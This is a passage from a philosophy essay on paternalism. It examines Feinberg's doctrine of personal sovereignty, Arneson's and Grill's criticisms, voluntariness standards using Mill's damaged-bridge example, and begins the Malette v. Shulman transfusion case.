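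A person needs some ability to make rational choices to have the right, which excludes infants and people in comas but includes nearly every adult. In *Harm to Self* Feinberg treats this ability as a threshold. Above it, some people are much wiser than others, but their extra wisdom, which he calls an "unused surplus" after Daniel Wikler, doesn't make them better qualified to run their own lives, let alone anyone else's. So the rescuers could be right that they have better judgment than the man, as Malcolm could be right about Angus's willpower, without gaining any claim to decide for him. They also don't need a high opinion of his judgment to respect his right, so Feinberg avoids Quong's difficulty with accurate low opinions.

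Feinberg says little about where the right comes from. He observes that nobody seriously doubts that Peru is a sovereign nation, although there is no single correct answer to how nations become sovereign. Perhaps people are simply the kind of thing that has sovereignty, so that "sovereign person" is as redundant as "sovereign state". He admits that he can't demonstrate the doctrine and hopes that readers will recognise it in the attitudes they already take towards themselves.

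Feinberg thinks the comparison between persons and states fails in one respect, which makes the individual's claim to be left alone stronger than the state's. Many people think that one state may invade another to stop it from exterminating part of its own population. Feinberg replies that this justification doesn't extend to individuals, because the parts of a nation are people with sovereign rights of their own, whereas the parts of a person are desires, purposes, limbs and organs, none of which has rights that an outsider could step in to protect.

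The rescuers might say they were protecting the man's ability to govern himself, which a police state would sooner or later destroy. Feinberg answers by imagining that the Canadian Parliament, following its own rules, votes unanimously to join the United States, and that other countries use threats and boycotts to prevent it. They are protecting Canada's future independence, but Canada could fairly complain that they have infringed its sovereignty now. If the right to decide includes the right to give up deciding, concern for someone's later autonomy doesn't entitle outsiders to overrule him today. Feinberg accepts this even for a person who voluntarily sells himself into slavery, a case Mill treated as an exception.

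### What the border encloses

International law defines a state's territory fairly precisely, but Feinberg concedes that the boundaries of a personal domain are obscure and controversial. He starts with the body. Sovereignty over one's body rules out unwanted surgery and caresses, and also includes the authority to decide what happens to it. If someone wants to be sterilised and a surgeon is willing, the state infringes that person's autonomy by forbidding the operation as wicked or imprudent. Consent is both necessary and sufficient for treating the body in these ways.

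Feinberg extends personal sovereignty beyond the body to some breathing space around it, which he compares to offshore fishing rights. Other people can violate this space with uninvited company, noises or smells, though it shrinks to nothing in a busy street. Sovereignty also covers land and possessions, and the decisions that shape a life, such as what to study, which career to enter, whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children. Which country to live in surely belongs with these decisions, so the rescuers intruded on the man twice, when they laid hands on him and when they decided where he would live.

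Feinberg borrows a test from Mill to decide whether other choices fall inside the domain. A decision is self-regarding, and so the person's own, if it primarily and directly affects only that person's interests. He describes a hard-working bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening, sleeps it off and goes fresh to work in the morning. The drinking saddens the colleagues who like him, sets a bad example to anyone who knows, and takes up evenings he could spend on something more useful. Feinberg thinks these effects on other people are too indirect to take the drinking outside the bachelor's domain. He says it would be preposterous for one country to invade another for setting a bad example or failing to stimulate the world economy.

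The border can move when other people depend on someone more heavily. *Harm to Self* describes a besieged fort where the men fire, the women load the muskets and the children put out the fires. At the height of the attack, a defender Feinberg calls John Wayne becomes bored and depressed and announces that he is going to kill himself, since his life is his own business. But his death would concern everyone in the fort, because they depend on him for their defense. Similarly, ten thousand self-supporting opium smokers may be no concern of anyone else's, but a society in which half the population smoked opium all day might not survive. Anyone who stops John Wayne for the sake of the other defenders is not acting paternalistically, even if he is also better off alive.

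Angus's decision about smoking belongs to him by Mill's test, but that doesn't show that Malcolm's shopping intruded on it. *Paternalism and Rights* (Groll 2018) discusses two cases that isolate the problem. Fatima is losing her hearing because she goes to very loud concerts without earplugs, and her friend Rob wants to keep her away from the next one. In the first case he hides her car keys, which violates her property rights. In the second she can get there only in Rob's car, so he hides his own keys. Many people would call Rob paternalistic in both cases, although Fatima has no right to his car, and borrowing it is hardly a private matter.

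Groll proposes a right that would cover both cases. He asks why Rob is interfering, rather than whether Fatima's choice is self-regarding. A competent person, he argues, has the right to be the only one who acts solely, or overridingly, for the sake of her own good, unless she authorises somebody else to do so. Presents and surprise parties don't violate this right, because we normally assume that the recipient would welcome them. Rob's refusal does violate it, even if he is right about her hearing, because he doesn't care whether Fatima wants his help. Malcolm would violate it too if he didn't care whether Angus wanted his help.

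Groll's extension gives Angus the complaint that Feinberg's list of protected things seems to deny him, but the right it adds depends on Rob's purpose instead of protecting a body, a house or a decision. Rob would not violate this right if he hid his keys because he disliked lending his car. Anyone who doubts Enoch's account because they doubt that a kind motive can make a permissible act wrong will doubt Groll's extension for the same reason. The man dragged across the border doesn't need the extension, because his rescuers interfered with things already on Feinberg's list.

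### The fishing boat and the jets

Feinberg says that a single foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters infringes its sovereignty, just as a squadron of jet fighters over its capital does, though the jets are a more serious infringement. A country that respects its neighbour's sovereignty won't defend the boat by pointing out that the intrusion was small and the fishing was good. Feinberg concludes that sovereignty is all or nothing, and that a person is entitled to absolute control of everything in his domain, however trivial.

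This rules out a compromise that many liberals would like. They may care a great deal about laws that interfere with religion or marriage and very little about laws that require seat belts, or red shirts in hunting season. But if seat belts fall within the personal domain, Feinberg doesn't let them defend the law as a minor invasion outweighed by the lives it saves. They should instead redraw the border to enclose only the critical decisions. According to *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005), it makes no difference on his theory how much harm the state wants to prevent or how little coercion it needs.

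Each choice therefore has complete protection or none. Even a carer who is right violates the person's sovereignty by interfering with a choice inside the border, however small, but not by interfering with one outside it. However, the boat and the jets can both be violations without being equally hard to justify, and Feinberg himself says that one is worse than the other. To show that no benefit can justify even the boat, he also needs a view about how a person's right is related to his good.

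### Four ways to relate a right to a good

*Harm to Self* lists four possibilities:

1. A person's right to decide and his good always coincide, because letting him decide is always best for him.
2. They usually coincide, but where they conflict his good takes priority.
3. They usually coincide, but where they conflict his right takes priority.
4. They usually coincide, but where they conflict we have to weigh one against the other.

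Suppose that the rescuers are right and the man is better off in the democracy, even counting the harm of dragging him there. This couldn't happen if right and good always coincided, but Feinberg thinks it implausible that they do. He also considers a weaker version, on which they coincide so reliably that public policy should treat them as always coinciding. Like the rule against all interventions that Dworkin considers, such a policy could forbid the rescue without showing that the rescue wronged the man.

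If the man's good takes priority, his right to decide is only a means to it, so the right has no force when it would prevent rescuers who are right about his good from helping him. He then has no right, as Feinberg puts it, to "go to hell on his own" if other people can stop him.

If his right takes priority, the rescuers wrong him however accurate they are, and they should have left him where he was. Feinberg prefers this view, the only one of the four that he thinks consistent with personal sovereignty. He had already leaned towards it in a note to *Legal Paternalism* (1971), where he says that interference in a person's own affairs violates legitimate boundaries "whether successful or self-defeating", like trespass in law or aggression between states.

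If the man's right is weighed against his good, it still counts against the rescuers when they are correct, because it doesn't depend on his good, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Feinberg classes this view as a form of hard paternalism, which makes sense because he is asking what the criminal law may do. On whether the rescuers wronged the man, however, it is much closer to Feinberg's own view than to the views that derive the right from the man's good. If an outweighed right still leaves a pro tanto wrong, the man has a complaint against accurate rescuers even if they did the right thing. Only if the right takes priority over his good do they wrong him in a way that their accuracy can neither remove nor outweigh.

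### In the place of the person interfered with

Feinberg asks readers who find it absurd that a person's right should defeat what is truly good for him to imagine being that person, and to consider why he might choose something that is in fact bad for him. He presumably didn't choose it because it was bad, since that would be irrational enough to cast doubt on whether the choice was voluntary. Perhaps he thought it was good for him, or at least harmless. He would then be glad to have a factual mistake corrected, but not to be overruled by people who disagree with him about where his interests lie or which risks are reasonable given his values. Or he may have known that the choice was bad for him and made it anyway, for the sake of other people or a cause, or because he cares more about the near future than the distant one. Feinberg asks whether anyone imagining himself in these positions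 would really prefer "repression for his own good" and, if not, how we can prefer it for others.

The argument is most convincing when applied to people who knowingly give up some of their own good. *Harm to Self* quotes Tom Beauchamp's example of a man who risks his life in a dangerous medical experiment to advance medicine. Telling him that the experiment is bad for him would be beside the point. The man at the border may be in the same position, if he was staying out of loyalty to his family. His rescuers could be right that he will be better off abroad, and he could have known it all along.

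A mistake of fact justifies less interference than the rescuers might hope. If the man wrongly believed that democracies shoot refugees, he would be glad to learn the truth. That is a reason to tell him, and perhaps to hold him for as long as that takes, but not to settle him permanently in another country if he still wants to go home once he knows the facts.

The case is harder for Feinberg if the man sincerely disagrees about his own good. If he thinks a life of obedience suits him, he will resent the people who overrule him because he thinks they are wrong. But we have supposed that they are right. Readers will automatically share his resentment if they forget this while imagining his position. To keep it in mind, they have to imagine thinking "I am mistaken about what is good for me, and they are not", and they might then feel much less indignant. The argument supports Feinberg's conclusion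 only if some resentment remains at that point.

Feinberg's best evidence that some resentment does remain is his remark that people who come to regret a choice may still not regret that nobody forcibly prevented them from making it. A woman who has left a miserable marriage may admit that her parents were right about her husband and still be glad that they didn't lock her in her room on the wedding morning. She fully accepts their judgment but denies that it would have entitled them to stop her. Feinberg needs this attitude, and it is common, though some people do wish that somebody had stopped them. But even widespread resentment doesn't prove that a right has been violated, since candidates also resent failing fair examinations. Imagining the man's position therefore helps us notice that we think of ourselves as sovereign without showing that we are right to think so.

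Feinberg also explains why paternalism feels insulting. According to *Harm to Self*, people who suffer it feel that someone has usurped their prerogatives, as if a stranger had walked into their house. The paternalist's justification then makes this worse by denying that they ever had those prerogatives. The insult here comes from the denial of a right, so a carer doesn't avoid it by judging the person's abilities accurately.

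### Arneson's charge of fanaticism

Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, accepts for the sake of argument that people have a right to autonomy and asks how strong it is. He calls a right strong if no combination of reasons ever justifies acting against it, and weak if good enough reasons sometimes do. He also borrows Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Infringing a right is doing what it forbids, which may or may not be wrong all things considered, and violating it is infringing it wrongly. Feinberg says that the rescuers violated the man's autonomy. Arneson would say that they certainly infringed his right to autonomy, if he had one, but that we need a further argument to show that they acted wrongly on balance.

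He argues that no right is strong, because every right protects an interest, and an act can infringe the right while hardly affecting the interest. His right to his property, for example, includes a right that nobody steal his spare shirt button. In his example about the right to life, a man is falling from the upper storey of a building when someone in a high-rise office shoots him dead for target practice. The shooting infringes the man's right not to be killed, but he would have hit the ground in a couple of seconds, so the life he loses is worth almost nothing.

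Paternalistic interference varies in the same way. A seat-belt law very slightly frustrates a driver's interest in running his own life, while a theocracy that regulates every significant choice frustrates it almost completely. The good at stake for the person can be enormous. Arneson thinks we should interfere if a tiny interference would prevent a catastrophe for the person, and he calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right whatever the consequences.

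The falling man is a better example for Feinberg than Arneson seems to notice. Most people would say that the marksman wrongs him, even though he loses only two seconds of life. If so, the size of the wrong doesn't depend only on the size of the loss, and it is easier to believe that the man dragged across the border is wronged even though he benefits. The example does support a claim about justification. If the shot would have prevented a disaster in the street below, the loss of two seconds of life would be a weak reason against firing it.

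A defender of Feinberg could also argue that the right against paternalism is unusual in who loses when we respect it. When we refuse to infringe one person's property rights to save another person's life, someone other than the right-holder bears the loss. In a case of pure paternalism, as Arneson himself says, the good weighed against the right always belongs to the person who holds it. If the rescuers had left the man in the police state, only he would have lost anything, and he had told them to leave him there. That makes Feinberg's refusal to interfere look less fanatical than refusing to break into a cabin to save a stranger from freezing.

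Arneson challenges this reply with the case of Tom, the Pouting Young Adult, who has lost a job he wanted, or a girlfriend, or a charming rabbit that somebody else adopted first. Tom decides to kill himself to express his disappointment. He isn't ill or deceived, and he knows he would get over it if he lived. On Feinberg's theory Tom has a right to do this, and it would apparently be wrong to stop him by force. Arneson thinks a theory that implies this has gone radically wrong, though he credits Feinberg with accepting the implication openly. It isn't so clear in this case that nobody else bears the consequences. The older Tom who would have been glad to be alive has no say, because Feinberg's right gives the present self authority over the future one.

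Arneson argues that a person is a trustee of his life and has a duty not to waste it. This goes further than charging Feinberg with fanaticism. If Tom's right is merely weak, someone who pulls him off the ledge infringes it for a very good reason, and Tom still has a small complaint. But if Tom is a trustee, his authority may never have extended to throwing his life away over a rabbit, and then his rescuer may not wrong him at all. Someone who finds Feinberg's absolutism impossible to believe can accept that Tom has only a small complaint without accepting that he may have none.

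It is uncertain how absolute Feinberg meant the right to be. Arneson notes that Feinberg allows governments to tax cigarettes partly to discourage smoking, and asks why harm to oneself should count as a reason for a tax but not for a criminal law. Feinberg answers that criminal punishment is so much more coercive that it differs in kind. But a tax designed to make people smoke less still looks rather like an intrusion, even if a smaller one. Either it doesn't intrude on the smoker's sovereignty, or sovereignty permits some intrusions. Arneson also can't find a clear commitment on whether the right is absolute against private individuals. *Harm to Self* offers some evidence, since Feinberg writes there that a person's right to govern himself outweighs any "right" of benevolent meddlers to manipulate him for his own advantage.

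Arneson also argues that good choosers gain almost nothing from accurate paternalism, while people who are much worse at making choices, through no fault of their own, could gain a lot. These bad choosers tend to have worse lives already. Arneson therefore suspects that anti-paternalism is an ideology of the good choosers. Feinberg's threshold is meant to give both groups the same right, but he argues that bad choosers lose far more from having it. This is a serious reason to think that accurate help is sometimes justified, but it doesn't show that bad choosers have less of a claim to be asked first.

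### A right that weighs five

An example with numbers makes it easier to see what accuracy changes. The numbers are purely illustrative, since nobody knows how to measure rights and welfare on one scale. Suppose that moving the man across the border gains him 10 if the rescuers are right about his good and costs him 10 if they are wrong, and that his right to decide weighs 5 against moving him. If p is the probability that they are right, his expected gain is

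10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Interference is justified, on this way of weighing things, when the expected gain is greater than 5, which happens when p is above 0.75.

| Probability that the rescuers are right | Expected gain | Weight of the right | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Rescuers who are right seven times out of ten would do the man some good on average, but not enough to justify overruling him. Rescuers who are certain to be right may overrule him. Mill's warning that outsiders usually interfere wrongly is about p, the probability that the rescuers are right, so it doesn't apply when p = 1. The weight of the man's right doesn't depend on p, so the rescuers do him the same pro tanto wrong at p = 1 as at p = 0.7. But at p = 1 the benefit outweighs that wrong, and the most he can ask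 for is an explanation or an apology.

So under a right of this kind, whether the rescuers wrong the man doesn't depend on how accurate they are, but the right doesn't protect him from a guardian. In practice it works like a demand for better evidence, raising how often the rescuers must be correct from more than half the time to more than three quarters.

To block the move at p = 1, we could make the right heavier. Any weight above 10 would be enough in this example. But if the secret police were about to arrest the man and the move would gain him 100, a right that weighed 11 would fail too. Any fixed weight will lose if the stakes are high enough. We could let the weight of the right rise with the stakes, on the ground that the most important decisions belong most to the person. But if it always rose at least as fast as the possible gain, no benefit to him could ever outweigh it, and the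 right would be absolute after all.

Other kinds of right don't depend on weight. A side constraint forbids an act whatever good it would do. A lexical ordering ranks options first by whether they respect the right, and uses welfare only to break ties. Grill (2010), in *Anti-paternalism and Invalidation of Reasons*, interprets Feinberg's position as invalidation rather than either of these. Invalidation means that the man's own good cannot count at all as a reason for limiting his liberty. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, describes antipaternalism as a filter that stops certain facts from being the reasons they would otherwise be.

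The difference appears when other people also benefit. Suppose the man's sister already lives in the democracy and would gain 3 from having him there. On the weighing view, the total at p = 1 is 10 + 3 − 5 = 8, so the rescuers may move him. Invalidation removes the 10, leaving 3 − 5 = −2, so they may not. If the sister would gain 6 instead, the balance under invalidation is 6 − 5 = 1. Invalidation alone would then permit the rescuers to move him for her sake, but a side constraint would still forbid it.

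*Harm to Self* supports more than one of these readings. Feinberg says that an anti-paternalist must argue that paternalistic reasons "never have any weight on the scales at all", which is invalidation. But he also calls autonomy a moral trump card that always takes precedence over preventing harm, which sounds more like a lexical ordering. On either reading, the rescuers should not have interfered with the man without a sister.

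Invalidation makes accuracy irrelevant most directly, because what the rescuers are right about is never counted. But it doesn't explain why the man has a complaint. Removing the 10 leaves the rescuers without a good reason for what they did, and acting without a good reason doesn't always wrong somebody. His complaint comes from the 5, so critics can reject the filter and keep the right. Grill argues that invalidation is unreasonable on at least four grounds, none of which assumes that people can be mistaken about their own good, and van Oosterum would weigh paternalistic reasons instead of excluding them. If they and Arneson are correct, a guardian may sometimes drag the man across the border, but their objections to absolute protection don't show that the guardian does him no wrong.

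All of this assumes the man's refusal was voluntary enough to be protected. Feinberg allows that he may have resisted out of "mere habit", and it isn't clear that a frightened man who clings to the only country he knows has made a choice.

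## The walker on the damaged bridge: when sovereignty permits interference

Feinberg's right protects choices, so a helper who stops something that was never really a choice might not violate it. In the usual example, from Mill's *On Liberty*, a man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill says that an officer, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

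Soft and hard paternalists agree up to this point but disagree about what may happen next. The officer has hold of the man on the bank and explains that the timbers are rotten. If the man didn't know and decides to go round by the road, nobody objects. If he says he knows about the timbers and still means to cross, a soft paternalist lets him go, but a hard paternalist may keep hold of him if crossing would be bad enough for him. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* calls the soft position weak and the hard one strong, and finds that Mill opposes the strong one but favours a degree of the weak one. Feinberg thinks only the hard kind is really paternalism.

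Taken literally, Mill's reason would permit far too much interference. Smokers don't desire lung cancer, but it doesn't follow that taking away their cigarettes leaves their liberty intact. Mill avoids this result by distinguishing certain harm from mere danger. When there is merely a danger, only the person at risk can judge whether his motive for running the risk is good enough. Other people should warn him and then leave him alone, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

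### How voluntary is voluntary enough

Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, develops Mill's exceptions into a general standard of voluntariness. Neurotic compulsion and drink make a choice less voluntary, just as coercion and ignorance do. The least voluntary choices include that of someone who sprinkles arsenic on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is salt. Feinberg says such choices are as alien to the person as somebody else's, so sovereignty doesn't protect them.

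Mill's walker fails the test through ignorance. A second might fail it because he is late and runs past the warning sign, and a third because he is drunk. A fourth might run onto the bridge because a robber is chasing him with a gun. His choice is hardly voluntary, but holding him on the bank would only leave him to the robber. So even if a choice fails the test, a helper may have to leave it alone. Feinberg similarly points out that nobody has good reason to stop a drunk who is walking home along a perfectly safe road.

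Few choices are fully voluntary, so Feinberg requires only that a choice be "voluntary enough", as Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. This standard rises with the size of the threatened harm and with how hard the harm would be to reverse. A tipsy man's decision to cross may be voluntary enough if the bridge spans a ditch and he risks wet feet, but not if it spans a gorge. If his choice scores 0.6 for voluntariness, the ditch might require 0.3 and the gorge 0.9.

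This is awkward for Feinberg, who did not want a person's good to determine what he has a right to do. It makes the tipsy man's right depend partly on how badly he could be hurt. A defender might call the higher standard a safety margin, because mistaking a confused choice for a clear one matters more when someone could die. But only fallible judges need that margin, so the defence would not apply to a carer who knew exactly how voluntary the choice was.

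A better defence is that a decision to risk death commits much more of a person's life than a decision to risk wet feet, so it must be more fully voluntary to count as his own. On this account, the gravity of the harm helps determine whether the choice is his. Applying Feinberg's standard therefore still requires knowing something about what is at stake for the person.

### What an accurate carer may do

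On the sovereignty view, a carer can be entitled to override a person's choice if the carer is right that it isn't voluntary enough, but not merely by being right about what is good for him. A carer who correctly thinks the walker doesn't know the bridge is damaged doesn't violate his right by pulling him back.

If the officer makes the same assumption and is mistaken, Feinberg thinks he was still justified in seizing the man, since most people don't want to run such risks. But that doesn't settle whether the officer wronged him. Mill denied any real infringement because the man did not desire to fall, and this reason is much weaker if the man knew about the danger and accepted it. It seems more natural to say that the officer briefly infringed the man's right, for a good reason, and owes him an apology.

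Accuracy can also remove permission to interfere. Soft paternalism allows a stranger to detain someone long enough to find out whether his choice is voluntary. A carer who already knows that the walker understands the risk has no such reason to detain him, and wrongs him by holding him even for a minute. This accuracy would especially protect eccentric people. In one of Feinberg's examples, a policeman may forcibly stop a man who is about to chop off his own hand with an axe, because we can presume that nobody would choose this voluntarily. A carer who could tell that the man was calm, informed and free would have to leave him alone.

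For most people, though, greater accuracy would mean more interference. In *Against Autonomy*, Conly draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people are so often irrational that their autonomous choices undercut their own goals. She concludes that we should stop treating autonomy as inviolable. But someone could accept her psychological claims, still treat autonomy as inviolable, and permit many of the same interventions, because on Feinberg's account mistaken reasoning and ignorance make a choice less voluntary.

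Ignorance alone could affect a large share of decisions. If each of a careful person's decisions depends on ten factual beliefs, each independently 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. About two in five of this person's decisions therefore rest on at least one mistake. Ordinary helpers would miss most of these mistakes, but a carer who detected every one would have many more opportunities to step in.

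Feinberg's defenders can reduce this number. A mistake has to be material, so it doesn't matter if the walker is wrong about when the bridge was built. The choice also has to threaten harm. And a choice can be voluntary "enough" despite ordinary confusion, since, as Arneson notes, Feinberg knows that a very high standard would make his defence of sovereignty trivial.

These limits still leave many important decisions open to interference. People marry partly because of false beliefs about each other, and a bad marriage can do great harm. Feinberg suggests that anti-paternalists would probably protect even a man's choice of a wife to satisfy his neurotic needs, though the marriage brings great unhappiness and ends in divorce. That seems right, but a standard that requires more voluntariness as the harm gets worse doesn't explain why.

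### Whether it is enough to tell him

The simplest remedy for ignorance is to tell the person the truth. Mill allows the officer to seize the walker only because there is no time to warn him. Similarly, he thinks the law may require a label on poison, because a buyer cannot want to be unaware that the bottle contains it, but shouldn't require a doctor's certificate in every case. If warnings always worked, a carer who noticed every mistake could give many warnings but would rarely be entitled to restrain anyone for longer than a warning takes.

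However, a person may hear the truth and not believe it. Feinberg imagines that Mr Roe asks Dr Doe for a drug. The doctor refuses because it will harm Roe physically, and Roe replies that the doctor is mistaken. Feinberg says the state should back the doctor, because on medical questions we presume the layman is wrong. If Roe took the drug, he would be acting on a false belief and would not be choosing to take something harmful. The state therefore protects him from his ignorance, even though the doctor has already told him the truth.

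The walker might react in the same way. The officer tells him that the timbers are rotten, and he answers that he has crossed every day for thirty years and they will hold. He is wrong. He may now cross if being informed means having heard the truth, but if it means believing the truth, the officer may hold him for as long as he disagrees. The second interpretation gives enormous power to a carer who is always right about the facts, because anyone who disagrees with such a carer about a fact is mistaken and would have to agree before being free to act.

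Feinberg says elsewhere that self-rule must include "a right to err", and it would be odd if this right never covered errors of fact. His defenders could say that whom to believe is also a person's own decision. Roe knows what doctors think and that they usually know more than he does, but he stakes his health on his own judgment, so we could treat him as knowingly taking the risk of being wrong. This departs from what Feinberg says about Roe, though it fits better with the rest of the sovereignty view. It also has the unpleasant consequence that we would sometimes have to let a man eat arsenic he thinks is salt because he doesn't trust the person warning him.

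A carer who can predict the future also complicates Mill's distinction between certainty and danger. Say the walker knows the bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing under him, and thinks his appointment is worth the risk. As far as he can tell, he faces only a danger, so Mill would leave the decision to him. But a carer might know the main beam will break this morning. The better the carer's predictions, the fewer cases count as mere danger from the carer's point of view. The walker can reconsider if he believes the prediction, but if he doesn't, he is in the same position as Roe.

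### Mistakes about what is worth doing

In another version of the conversation, Roe accepts that the drug is likely to harm him but says the pleasure will be worth it. Feinberg finds this the most troublesome case. If the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violently painful death, we would have strong grounds to presume the choice was not voluntary. If it were harmful in the way cigarettes are, the risk might be unreasonable, but plenty of normal people voluntarily take that kind of risk. The state should keep reminding them of the medical facts but should not ban the drug.

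Feinberg has to explain why Roe should lose his protection if he is wrong about the drug's effects but keep it if he is wrong about whether the pleasure is worth the damage. Part of Feinberg's answer is that a state with the power to declare people's philosophical convictions unsound would inevitably misuse it. This is a good reason to distrust governments, but it doesn't apply to a carer who is right about what is worth having and would not misuse the power. If there are truths about what makes a life go well, Roe may be as ignorant of them as he was of the drug's effects.

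Arneson thinks Feinberg's largely subjective theory of welfare somewhat supports his position. On this theory, a person's good ultimately depends on what that person wants for its own sake. If only the satisfaction of desires is at stake, it is easier to believe that a person's right should always come before his good. The theory also leaves fewer ways for Roe to be wrong about his own good.

Feinberg's defenders have a better reply, which doesn't depend on any theory of welfare. The man who eats arsenic means to season his eggs, so he isn't doing what he intends, whereas Roe the pleasure-seeker is, even if he would be wiser to want something else. A carer could know every truth about value and still have no grounds for saying that the choice wasn't Roe's.

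But mistakes of fact can also shape what people want. Arneson points out that a basic desire may depend on a false belief, so that correcting the belief would end the desire. On Feinberg's standard, a choice that comes from such a desire may be substantially nonvoluntary. For example, a pilgrim might know that the timbers are rotten but think it worth risking his life to pray beside a saint's bone, which actually came from a sheep. His mistake is factual and material, so Feinberg's standard seems to let a carer who knows about the bone hold him back until he accepts the truth about it, although religion is one of the things Feinberg most clearly leaves to the individual.

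A defender could say that only mistakes about the act and its risks matter, such as those about the timbers. That would protect the pilgrim from interference, but it would also protect a father who runs onto the bridge to save a daughter who is in fact safe at home. Most people would grab him first and explain afterwards. It is hard to find a rule that treats the two men differently without making an exception for religion.

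### Who decides whether the choice is his

After someone stops the man with the axe, Feinberg would give him a chance to show an official tribunal that he is calm, competent and free. The stronger the presumption that his choice isn't voluntary, the more careful the procedure and the stricter the standards of evidence should be. The tribunal must determine whether the choice is really his without judging whether it is wise. Keeping these questions separate matters because the strangeness of a choice is part of the evidence that it isn't voluntary, so people who disapprove of a choice can easily persuade themselves that nobody could have made it freely.

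A reliably accurate carer could reach the right answer without the tribunal. But if the carer alone decides when the right applies, the person's position begins to look like the revocable local autonomy that Feinberg contrasts with sovereignty. A defender could reply that the right depends on whether the choice is voluntary, not on anyone's judgment of it. If so, a carer who correctly stops an involuntary act does not wrong the person by stopping him, but might still wrong him by refusing to listen to him.

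People can sometimes arrange for someone else to overrule them. Feinberg describes a guest with a drinking problem who asks his host not to pour him more than two drinks at next week's party, whatever he says at the time. When the guest demands a third, the host should follow the earlier request, because it was more voluntary and better reflects his settled wishes. Malcolm might say the same about Angus, whose decision to quit was probably more voluntary than his purchases at the shop counter would have been. But Angus, unlike the guest, never asked anyone to enforce his decision.

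### Arneson's attack from two sides

Arneson thinks the voluntariness standard forces Feinberg to defend himself from two sides. On one side are hard antipaternalists, who would protect any choice a competent adult makes without coercion, however ignorant or hasty. Arneson once tried to defend a position close to this in *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980), where he called Feinberg's standard "a very severe hedging" of Mill's ban.

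He argues that Feinberg's comparison with states supports the hard antipaternalists. A sovereign nation may base its policies on dreams and delusions. Nobody thinks the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from acting on demonstrably false theories without violating Mexico's right to govern itself. He asks why a deluded person should have less protection than a deluded country.

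Feinberg could answer that a nation's decisions must also meet a standard of voluntariness. In his example of Canada voting to join the United States, Parliament follows its own rules. If soldiers had held guns to the members' heads, or someone had drugged them, Canada would not have decided anything. This is a good answer for duress and impairment, but it doesn't cover ignorance, since a parliament that votes on the basis of false figures has still voted. Ignorance also gives an accurate carer the most opportunities to interfere. Someone who takes the comparison with states seriously may therefore want a stricter view than Feinberg's, on which the carer must tell people the truth and then let them decide.

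Arneson also doubts that hasty choices are foreign to the people who make them. A man who impulsively races his car along a foggy, winding road may be acting in character, and may be glad to be that sort of person even if he crashes. Feinberg's defenders can accept this. If voluntariness depends on a person's settled dispositions, haste should count against a choice only when it is out of character. Anyone who wanted to stop the driver for his own sake would then need to know him well first, though protecting other drivers could be a separate reason to stop him.

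Hard paternalists, by contrast, question why voluntariness should matter so much. Arneson says a lucky person can have a wonderful life without making many highly voluntary choices, while an unlucky one can voluntarily choose one disaster after another. He regards voluntary choice as a tool that sometimes works, and thinks it is a mistake to "make a fetish" of it. But Feinberg cares about voluntariness because it shows whether a decision was the person's own, and even a disastrous decision can be.

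Arneson has a stronger objection to the threshold. Two people may make almost identical choices, one just voluntary enough and the other just short of it, and Feinberg protects the first completely while allowing others to overrule the second. We could avoid this by letting the strength of the complaint vary with how voluntary the choice is. A carer who overruled a choice because she correctly judged that it fell slightly short would then still do the person a pro tanto wrong, though a smaller one. Feinberg would be reluctant to accept this, because he treats sovereignty as all or nothing.

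### Consent after the rescue

Eric Chwang's dissertation, *The Duty Against Paternalism* (2003), would protect defective choices as well. Chwang thinks liberals should have taken freedom as their ideal instead of autonomy. Only rational creatures can be autonomous, but children, people with severe mental impairments and animals can all be free, and their freedom is worth protecting even when they choose badly. We protect it by intervening only with their consent. On this view, the walker's ignorance doesn't by itself entitle the officer to seize him.

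But Chwang allows consent to come after the intervention. If the walker learns about the timbers and approves of what the officer did, his consent can justify it, and the officer may act before the walker has given it. The carer mainly needs to be right about whether the person will consent. This makes little practical difference with most ignorant walkers, since they will be grateful, but it matters more with the man who insists that the timbers will hold. If he never changes his mind, he never consents, and his mistake doesn't give the officer permission to restrain him.

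Feinberg's defenders can object that later consent is too easy to obtain. The man dragged across the border may come to love the democracy he tried to stay out of, partly because his rescuers made him live there. On Feinberg's theory, as Arneson explains it, this change of mind does not make the interference less paternalistic. Young people who start smoking to look stylish may know that older smokers usually regret it, but the choice is still theirs. If gratitude in twenty years were enough to justify interference, a carer who could reliably predict it could overrule them today.

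Chwang might reply that approval counts as consent only when the intervention hasn't manufactured it. That would exclude some of the worst cases, but it would be hard to apply to any intervention that changes the course of a person's life. Creatures that can never consent are also a problem for him. A dog that runs onto the bridge won't understand afterwards why its owner grabbed its collar. Chwang says the conviction that we may restrain such creatures for their own good is consequentialist, not liberal. Feinberg can say more simply that the dog has no right to decide, so the owner doesn't violate one.

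## The transfusion against a written refusal: trespass without harm

Like the officer at the bridge, who has no time to ask the walker what he wants, a doctor in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, couldn't ask his patient on 30 June 1979, but she had already answered in writing. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) describes the case. An ambulance brought in Georgette Malette, 57, who was unconscious and bleeding heavily, with severe head and face injuries. The car she was in had collided head-on with a truck, killing her husband, who was driving. David Shulman, a family doctor who worked two or three shifts a week in the emergency department, ordered glucose and then Ringer's Lactate, a fluid that replaces lost volume. If that fails to raise the blood pressure, the standard next step is blood, which carries oxygen to the tissues.

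At about this time a nurse found a card in Malette's purse. It was printed in French and signed, but not dated or witnessed. On it Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and asked that nobody give her blood or blood products under any circumstances. She stated that she fully realised the implications and had no objection to substitutes such as Ringer's Lactate. The staff told Shulman straight away. In the X-ray department, Malette's blood pressure then fell sharply and she had more and more trouble breathing. Shulman decided that she needed blood to preserve her life and health, and he gave it to her himself.

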